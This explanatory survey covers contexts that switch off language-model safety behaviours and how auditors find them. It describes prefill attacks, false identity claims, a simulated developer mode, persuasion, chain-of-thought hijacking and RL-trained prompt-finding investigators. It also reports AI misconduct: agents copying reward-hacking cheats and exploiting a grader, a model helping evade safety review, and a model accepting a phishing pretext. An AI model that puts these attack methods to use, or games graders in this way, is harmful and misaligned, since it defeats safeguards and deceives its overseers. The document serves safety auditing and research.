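# Searching for the conditions that switch off a model's safety behaviours

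## What it means for a context to switch off a safety behaviour

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. Their developers train them to refuse requests for dangerous help, tell the truth, and act cautiously when they control tools such as an email account. These safety behaviours are tendencies that depend on what else is in the prompt. A role, an answer format or another AI agent's example can switch one off. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, search for contexts that do this and try to identify which part of each is responsible.

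Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the model is given one of these questions with its four lettered options, it often starts to refuse, but if it is also told to reply with a single letter, it picks one, usually the correct one. Over 154 questions that the model mostly refused in open-ended form, the instruction lowered the average probability that its reply would start with "I" (as in "I cannot") from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Both prompts included the options, so the options cannot explain the change. These figures are probabilities of a first word, not counts of refusals, but the word is a good indicator of refusal because "I"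 opened 99.5% of the model's refusals to open-ended questions and 1.7% of its other replies.

The single-letter instruction is an inhibitor, a part of the context whose presence lowers the rate of a safety behaviour while the request or task stays the same. Write x for the request and c for the added context. The behaviour rate P(safe | x) is the share of sampled replies to x that show the safety behaviour, and the effect of c is the drop in that rate:

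drop = P(safe | x) − P(safe | x, c)

Suppose a model refuses x in 90 of 100 samples without c and in 50 of 100 with c. The refusal rate drops by 40 percentage points. The effect can also be expressed as an odds ratio, which is the factor by which c multiplies the odds of refusal. The odds of a behaviour are its rate divided by one minus its rate, so here they fall from 9 (0.9/0.1) to 1 (0.5/0.5), and the odds ratio is 1/9. An odds ratio below one means that c makes the safety behaviour less likely.

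In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer odds because percentage points don't show relative change. A fall in refusals from 99% to 95% and a fall from 50% to 46% are both four points, but the first makes failures five times as common (odds ratio 0.19), while the second makes them only slightly more common (0.85). There is a case for reporting the percentage-point change as well as the odds ratio, since a four-point fall means four extra failures per hundred requests whatever the starting rate. The odds ratio is also unusable when a model always refuses without c, because the starting odds are then infinite.

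An inhibitor is specific to a model and a request. For example, the single-letter instruction cannot inhibit refusal of a question that the model would have answered without it.

Often nothing alerts the user or the operator (the person or company that deployed the model and wrote its standing instructions, the system prompt) that an inhibitor has switched off a safeguard. The context itself may look harmless. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviours and then edits the prompt to see what drives them. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the pipeline traced this to a system-prompt instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model whose system prompt included the instruction to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name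 for a tool call. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. An operator who writes such a rule probably just wants output that another program can read, but the rule also leaves no room for a warning. Karvonen and colleagues picked these cases by hand and treat the pipeline's written explanations as fallible, so the measured change after an edit is firmer evidence than those explanations.

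### Other reasons for the same drop

A fall in the refusal rate does not by itself show that c switched a safeguard off, because some contexts make the request acceptable. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines models that refuse to help people get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. If a user explains that a rule is of this kind and the model then helps, the formula above does not apply, because refusing was no longer the safe behaviour. However, a user can also give that explanation falsely, and the model receives the same words in both cases.

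A model can also lose an ability that the safeguard depends on. It has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and it may not understand one written in cipher or a mixture of languages. An auditor can check this by asking the model, in the same context, to restate the request or judge its purpose. If the model can do neither, it does not understand the request, and its failure to refuse is little evidence of how it would behave if it did.

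Pressure may lead an agent to misbehave while its safeguard is still working against the act, because a threat of replacement, or a goal that conflicts with what people want from it, gives the agent something like a reason to misbehave. In that case, we would expect the agent to object in its replies, or to misbehave less as the harm grows. If the safeguard were off, the severity of the harm should make little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues varied such conditions across 23 models and 11 simulated tasks, and found that stated goals and goal conflicts had some of the largest effects. They also warn that a single failure can have more than one explanation. A model that resists shutdown may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the researchers may have tuned the scenario until it produced the behaviour, as they perhaps could have done for any behaviour. Their remedy is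 to remove the threat, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the rate of the behaviour changes.

These explanations can be very hard to separate. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attack in which one model rewrites a harmful request until another model complies. The rewritten request often uses a fictional scenario, and in one case the models wrote made-up news articles that could serve as fake news. The models may have failed to detect the harm, which is the paper's explanation for many such failures. They may also have detected it, but the fictional frame stopped the refusal. The story's instructions may have outweighed a safeguard that was still active, or the models may have treated the task as ordinary fiction, which people often request for good reasons. The transcript looks the same in every case. Asking the model afterwards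 whether the article could mislead people helps a little, but a "yes" to a new question does not show that the model detected the danger while it was writing.

### Measuring a behaviour rate

Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. One reply from a model is therefore weak evidence of how often it behaves a certain way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, the replies to between 18% and 28% of the requests did not all get the same label. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched the label from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling across temperatures.

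That advice is for deciding whether a model mostly refuses. Estimating a rate takes more samples. At a true rate of 50%, thirty samples give a standard error of about 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 13 points. Karvonen and colleagues use thirty samples per prompt, and their evaluation counts an edit as having an effect only if it moves the rate by at least 50 points, so it would miss inhibitors with small effects.

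At this scale, the judge that labels each reply is usually another language model, and it should be asked a narrow question. Karvonen and colleagues choose one yes-or-no question before they edit the prompt and use the same question for every version. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the exact act to look for, such as suppressing a particular message, and revise the instructions until the judge rarely makes mistakes.

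Replies to harmful requests need more than two labels, because a reply that does not refuse may still give no harmful help. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent instead wrote a warning to keep detergent away from children. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases counted this as a successful jailbreak (a prompt built to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse). Another model, asked how to mine cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices, explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and a judge model also counted that as a success.

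Judges agree much better about refusals than about harm. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 replies to jailbreak prompts and the same written criteria. Five of them show the pattern:

| Judge | Did not refuse | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 22.0% |
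| gpt-oss-20b | 61.2% | 24.8% |

When used as judges, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b gave nearly the same rate for how often the target model failed to refuse, but one gave a rate of harmful help more than three times the other's. On a second set of 900 replies, the Llama judge labelled none as harmful help and still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of items, because most of the replies were plain refusals. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when a judge misses every case of harmful help. Bin Safi recommends publishing both rates along with the number of replies under each label. Davis and colleagues report an even larger spread between judges, from 6% to 88% success for one attack, but there the judge also steered the attack, so the replies differed too.

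Judge errors that vary with the context are the worst kind for anyone searching for inhibitors. The small judges in Bin Safi's study tended to label harmful answers as evasive when they came inside a story. Two of these judges recognised none of the 26 fictional replies that the reference judge had labelled harmful help. An auditor relying on either would have seen fiction lower the refusal rate and wrongly concluded that the replies contained nothing dangerous. Judges can also make the opposite error. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge labelled as harmful 5 of 97 replies that both human raters considered safe, and it never mislabelled a harmful reply as safe. A human check should cover replies both with and without c.

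A search should also closely examine replies that fall between refusal and compliance. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models that listen to speech, compared a judge with human annotators in 360 cases. They disagreed in 54, and 52 of those disagreements involved deflection, where the model responds but goes off topic.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests in one benchmark and still helped with 11.7% of the harmful ones. So a context that raises refusals may not make a model safer, and one that lowers them may only reduce needless refusals. Running harmless versions of the same requests through the same context helps distinguish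 these cases from real changes in safety.

### Inside the model

Everything so far needs only the model's replies. Some methods also examine the model's internal computations, and they rely on a few facts about the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a component called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

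new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats. Only attention moves information between positions, so an instruction at the top of a prompt can affect a refusal only if attention heads carry its influence forward to where the reply begins.

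A direction is a vector in the same space as these states. Researchers often compute one by subtracting the average state for one group of prompts from the average for another. Projecting a new state onto this direction shows how far it leans towards one group. For the refusal direction, the two groups are prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers.

Measurements of this kind help somewhat with the problem of the fictional news articles. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form. They compared the model's average internal states for the two, both at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that introduce the reply. When roleplay overturned a refusal, the difference between harmful and harmless stayed strong at the request but weakened where the reply begins. Editing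 the internal states to undo selected effects of the roleplay brought refusals back. These results look much more like a disabled safeguard than a failure to recognise harm. They do not settle the news-article case, because the automated attack disguises the harmful request, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues left it undisguised.

The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the model. Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), contrastive changes to the prompt and controlled experiments on combinations require only sending prompts and reading replies, which is usually all that outsiders can do with a commercial model. The first-word measure in the single-letter example also requires the model's token probabilities. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite internal states as a few features that people can often interpret, require reading those states. So do most forms of feature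 attribution, which scores how much each token, component or feature contributed to an output. Activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another, and ablation, which removes a component's contribution, require changing the computation as it runs.

More access to a model does not always give better evidence about causes. Anyone who can sample from the model can delete a suspected line from the prompt and count how often the behaviour occurs without it. In a blog post about their pipeline, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from tools that only read internal states as suggestive, and checking them where possible by changing the prompt or the internal states.

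## Documented cases of refusal, honesty and caution failing

### The start of the answer

Some of the largest measured drops in refusal come from writing the start of the model's reply for it. Chat services usually let people write only their own side of a conversation, but anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can also write the first words of the reply and have the model continue from there. Some companies offer programmers the same option, which has harmless uses such as setting the format of an answer.

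In November 2026, FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, tried to bypass the safeguards of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

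The model continues from an opening written for it just as it would from its own words. Refusals normally come in the first few words, so once a reply has begun by agreeing, the model is more likely to keep helping than to refuse. It could still break off and refuse, but in the worst case Kimi K3.1 Pro almost never did.

FAR.AI had found the same pattern in May 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), the model blocked every direct request, but 99.6% of attacks succeeded when the supplied opening made the model appear to have already judged the request safe. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the prompts had not simply confused it.

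The risk is greatest for open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, point out that closed models typically have external defences, while open-weight models rely mainly on safeguards learned in training. Developers also cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the user claims, and who the user seems to be

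Two of the prompts tested on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims. One gave the user a made-up privileged identity and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The other simulated a developer's test mode and succeeded every time. It was written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes.

Real attackers often make much simpler claims. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, described prompt logs that attackers had left behind when using coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Users said that they owned the equipment, or that the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws), and in many cases the model helped without asking for proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs.

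In one log, the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send an "account update" to people on several large mailing lists. The model objected that many of them had never had an account and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the site. The model accepted this and reversed its assessment. It also invented an innocent explanation for the dataset names, which had suggested that the addresses came from other companies.

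These logs show that claims of permission can work outside a laboratory, but they are weak evidence of how often they do. The logs record only what the attackers tried, and nobody sent the same requests with and without the claim. The claims are also sometimes true, since security professionals do ask for this kind of help.

In another log, a user asked for a tool to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic, and the model built it after some questions about the target. The model began to object when later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then the user already had the basic tool.

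A model's safety behaviour can also depend on who it thinks the user is. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on open models such as Llama 2, changing the perceived user either by describing a persona in the prompt or by adding a vector to the model's internal states. Changing the persona drew out harmful content more effectively than trying to control refusal directly, and the internal edits worked better than the prompt descriptions. Some personas led the model to interpret dangerous questions more charitably. The models are too old for their refusal rates to be a good guide to current ones, but the study gives auditors a reason to vary the apparent user even when nobody claims permission.

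Persuasion can lead models to comply with objectionable requests even when the user doesn't claim a false identity. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested techniques that influence people, such as appeals to authority and to what others do. They asked for insults and for help making restricted chemical compounds. PsyPost reports that in their earlier experiment, compliance rose from 33.4% of conversations without persuasion to 72.1% with it. They later tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. According to the news site gentic.news, overall compliance in the published study rose from 35% to 51%, and newer models were more resistant.

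This effect is much smaller than the one FAR.AI measured, and the baseline compliance rate was much higher. The model already complied with these requests a third of the time, so its safeguard against them was weak. An insult is also a mild harm, so the result may not carry over to requests that models almost always refuse.

### Long reasoning and long conversations

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that a long enough stretch of harmless reasoning can make these models less safe. Developers had some grounds to expect the opposite, because reasoning gives a model room to consider whether a request is harmful. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned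 at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

They then built an attack around this weakness. An attacker model writes a difficult puzzle with the harmful request near the end, then revises the prompt based on whether the target refuses and how long it reasons. On 100 requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Three older attacks on reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 22% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet.

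Length can't take all the credit for this, because the attacker model also recasts the request in the puzzle's terms and gets several attempts. On GPT-5 mini, which has a setting for reasoning effort, the attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. With only 50 requests per setting, those differences could easily be due to chance.

A test on Qwen3-14B better isolates the effect of reasoning length. Zhao and colleagues placed the same puzzle before every request and cut off the reasoning at six lengths between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. They projected the model's internal state at the last token of the input onto the refusal direction. As the reasoning grew longer, this projection shrank for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones. They call the effect refusal dilution and suggest that the harmful words become too small a share of the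 text the model attends to. However, a smaller projection does not always mean fewer refusals.

Long conversations may also weaken safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a statement about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, OpenAI wrote that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how much of the problem comes from length itself and how much from what people tend to say in long conversations, such as repeated pleas or details that make a harmful request seem reasonable.

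Repeating a false statement can lead a model to affirm it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven models in which the same false statement was repeated within a conversation. The share of responses that affirmed it ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the model. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the statement, so checking only one turn could miss the failure.

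### The example of other agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's bad behaviour can spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 preregistered experiments to measure this for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to get round the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

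When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between 94% and 4% may overstate the effect of the example. The agents in these teams produced the record themselves, so accepted cheats may have turned up mostly on problems that were easy to cheat on. In a later experiment Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record, which removes that difficulty:

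| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect of one accepted cheat is still very large. For gpt-5.6-luna it multiplied the odds of cheating by about 30.

The 44% in the first row is surprising for a model that cheated only 7% of the time alone. Most of it is probably due to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that a submission would be labelled accepted if its code passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. A plain description of the grading system was therefore an inhibitor even without an example of cheating.

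Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy a cheat. The acceptance label may act as permission, or the code may show them a method that works. The evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code stayed the same. But in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

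The effect also carried over to new tasks. When given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so much of the influence seems to have come from the conversation itself.

Warnings from honest teammates helped less once the system had approved an example of cheating. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the example had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked accepted.

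Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

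A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that the first cheat can also arise without help. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 Gemini agents. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter reported the cheating. A single group cannot show how many agents would have found the exploit on their own.

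An agent's status in a group may also affect whether it refuses. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which lower-status agents were more likely to follow harmful requests.

### Ordinary details of a task

Many operators ask for short answers to save time or money. Giskard, a company that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that such instructions made several models less likely to resist false information. Their scores for avoiding made-up facts fell by up to 20%. Giskard's explanation is that a model needs space to correct a false assumption in a question, and a very short answer may leave room only to go along with it. The "NO other text" rule in Karvonen and colleagues' audit had a similar effect.

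An irrelevant detail, such as a project's location, may also reduce a model's caution. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code, adding terms that are politically sensitive in China to some of the prompts. Without such terms, 19% of the code had security vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%.

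CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of terms and collected five replies to each prompt, or 250 replies per combination. If the replies were independent, the standard error of the difference between 19% and 27.2% would be nearly 4 points, so the gap is about twice the standard error. Some gaps of that size would appear by chance among 121 combinations, so the Tibet figure alone is modest evidence. A fresh set of tasks using only that term would give a better estimate of its effect.

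### Competing training objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation that fits many of these cases. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. A single reply can usually satisfy all three objectives, but in some contexts they conflict, and the model may then put another objective ahead of avoiding harm. For example, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a reply that has begun by agreeing, and a careful correction would break an operator's instruction to answer in one sentence.

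Wei and colleagues tested part of this idea on GPT-4 by instructing it to begin its reply in an agreeable way. The attack worked less well when they asked it to begin with a simple greeting instead. Both prompts specified how to begin, so the agreeable wording itself seems to have mattered.

Their paper also describes a different cause, which they call mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle, so a model may understand an unusual request without having learned to refuse it. This could account for some of the same cases, because safety training may include few replies that begin with agreement and then turn into a refusal, or few harmful requests that follow 40,000 tokens of puzzle-solving. More varied training examples should help if the problem is coverage, but if the objectives compete, developers may have to change how training balances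 them.

Competition does not easily explain the results on reasoning length. In the Qwen3-14B test, the puzzle and its instructions stayed the same, so something about the added reasoning must have weakened the internal refusal signal. The CrowdStrike result is also hard to explain this way, because mentioning Tibet does not conflict with writing secure code. CrowdStrike speculated that training DeepSeek's models to follow the Chinese government's political line had produced an unintended side effect.

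In other cases the context may have changed what the model took the rules to be. A model that believes a user's claim of permission may see no conflict between helping and avoiding harm. Vaid looked for this inside Llama-3.1-8B with a probe, a simple detector trained on internal states. The scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told outright that cheating was permitted. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but both scores are clearly above zero. At least in this small model, an example of cheating seems to register partly as permission.

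The biggest weakness of the competing-objectives explanation is that people can apply it after almost any failure by naming some objective that must have overridden the safety behaviour. It is more useful when it predicts which change will restore that behaviour. For instance, if brevity prevents a model from correcting errors, the model should correct them when allowed an extra sentence to do so. If it still repeats the error, brevity was probably not the main cause.

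### What the cases mean for a search

An auditor who thinks only about attackers will miss many of these conditions. Supplied openings and false identities are deliberate attempts to make a safeguard fail, but people can ask for a short answer, explain how a grading system works or mention where a factory is without any bad intentions. To find inhibitors like these, auditors can test ordinary sentences from real system prompts, task descriptions and agent logs.

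Auditors also need to be able to write to every part of the context that could affect the model's behaviour. Someone who can type only in a chat box cannot supply the start of an answer or edit a record of teammates' work. A good result on direct requests is weak evidence of how a model will behave when these other channels are used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request but failed almost completely when tested through other channels.

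An auditor can test a single phrase by adding it to a varied set of requests and comparing the rates with and without it. If the effect is large, a small set is enough. The text used on Kimi K3.1 Pro worked across every type of threat that FAR.AI tried, so even a small set of requests would have exposed it. Smaller effects take many more replies to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 410 independent replies with the phrase and 410 without it.

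Conditions that build up over many turns are harder to search for, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with each turn. Ten options for each of six user messages give a million conversations. Auditors can narrow the search by starting with recorded conversations and inserting the same test request at an early, a middle and a late point. If the model fails only at the late point, they can replace the earlier messages with neutral text of the same length. If it still fails, that suggests the conversation's length is the cause, rather than something in the messages, and if it stops failing, the reverse is more likely. They should also sample several turns, since a model's behaviour may vary from one turn to the next, or become more careful as the user's aim becomes clearer.

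Because inhibitors are specific to a model, auditors have to repeat these tests for each new model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models in July by estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. Closed models often have external filters, so a blocked attack doesn't necessarily show that the model itself would have refused.

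## Red-teaming by people, auditor agents and trained attackers

Auditors use red-teaming when they know which failure would matter but not which contexts produce it, so they don't yet have a suspected phrase to test. They search through possible contexts, which requires some starting ideas, a way to propose the next context, a score for each result, and a rule for stopping.

For example, someone testing whether a customer-service model will lie might start by guessing that it would do so to protect its employer's reputation. They write a complaint about a faulty product, judge how honest the model's reply is, and rewrite the complaint to make an honest reply more awkward. They repeat this until the model lies or they run out of time.

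The stopping rule can have a large effect on the reported result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 22% after 25 attempts and 92% after 250. Two teams could therefore report very different success rates for the same weakness because one made ten times as many attempts.

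### People

Shapira et al. (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, put six AI agents on a live Discord server and gave them email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted access to a command line. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over 14 days, some making ordinary requests and others probing for weaknesses. They found ten vulnerabilities and recorded six safety behaviours.

People are good at noticing unexpectedly odd replies and following them up. But Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that such open-ended exploration is expensive and hard to scale. It is also hard to repeat exactly on the next model, which matters because inhibitors differ between models.

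### Petri, an auditor agent

In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that uses an AI agent, called the auditor, to do much of this work. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation to explore. The auditor makes a plan from it, writes a system prompt for the target model, and plays the user. For example, one built-in seed is about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) towards a user in a manic episode, so the auditor invents that user and carries on the conversation.

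The auditor also invents any tools the scenario needs. When the target tries to send an email or open a file, no email is sent and no file is opened. Instead, the auditor writes the result that the target reads. This makes it easy to build a fictional company with an inbox full of documents.

If the target objects to a message, the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The target has no record of the abandoned branch. A failure on the fifth branch still counts, but anyone who sees only that branch will overestimate how easily the target fails. The abandoned branches are also useful because two branches that split at the same message are close to a contrastive pair, although the auditor often changes several things at once.

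When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript on a list of qualities, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. By default, it limits each conversation to 30 turns. The auditor also can't write the start of the target's replies unless the researcher turns that option on, because many leading models no longer allow it. A default audit can therefore miss the supplied openings that worked so well on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

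In Petri's first run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 close behind, to about 0.44 for the worst models. Scores for deceiving the user were all below about 0.08. The scores average a judge's ratings and are not failure rates, so 0.15 could mean a few serious failures or many mild ones. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many possible edge cases.

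The scores also depend on which seeds people write. Suppose a quarter of the seeds give a model some reason to deceive, and it deceives in a fifth of those conversations, or 5% of the total. If the researchers then double the number of seeds by adding ones that give it no reason to deceive, the figure falls to 2.5% with no change in the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls the mix of seeds "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models instead of relying on the absolute values. In that version, each of 181 seeds ran only once per auditor model, which is too few runs to estimate how often a model fails on any one seed.

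Petri still depends heavily on human hypotheses. When writing seeds, Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time brainstorming behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then try the draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and rewrite them after reading the transcripts. The auditor fills in the details, but it is unlikely to explore a kind of situation that no seed describes.

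Anthropic encountered this gap in 2026. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours seen in those incidents, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. Such a test is easy to specify after an incident, but the audit could have caught the problem only if somebody had thought of the test beforehand.

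Auditor agents can also narrow the search by fixating on their early hypotheses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that tended to do this. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings helped, probably because the copies did not all start with the same wrong idea.

### Training a model to write the prompts

An auditor like Petri's is a general-purpose model following instructions. Another approach is to train a model specifically to find prompts that produce a given behaviour. Li and colleagues call such a model an investigator.

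The researchers start with a reverse model. Getting a reply from a prompt only requires running the target model, but it is hard to work out which prompt would produce a given reply. They therefore run the target on a large number of prompts, collect its replies, and train another model to take a reply and propose a prompt that could have led to it. At this stage its proposals are usually on the right topic, but many don't produce the desired reply.

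Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of some reward, then improves the proposals. For a desired reply y, the investigator writes several prompts x. The reward for each is

log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x. Training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts with higher rewards. This signal is much richer than a count of successes, because it can rank two prompts that both fail.

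The reverse model alone succeeded on 42% of 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and reinforcement learning raised this to 98%. The investigator had 25 candidate prompts for each request. With that many independent attempts, even a method that succeeded on 20% of them would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also made the prompts more alike. In some runs the investigator mostly learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which earns a high reward but is little help in finding what weakens a safeguard. Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators, penalising each for prompts that earlier ones would have written. Together, the investigators kept the 98% success rate and produced a much wider variety of prompts.

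Investigators can search for broader behaviours too. The researchers describe the behaviour in words, train one model to write replies that fit the description, and train another to find prompts that lead to those replies. This method got the target to support 85% of the common misconceptions tested, again with 25 candidates each. For the belief that red capes anger bulls, the investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull to charge. The question doesn't mention the false belief, and a curious person could easily ask it.

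Human ideas still enter through the training data. The reverse model for jailbreaks learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, which may include jailbreaks that people wrote. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with machine-written conversations, the investigator still succeeded on every request to Llama-3.1-8B, but the success rate of its prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to zero. One explanation is that the investigator had learned general tricks from people, and without those tricks it found weaknesses particular to Llama.

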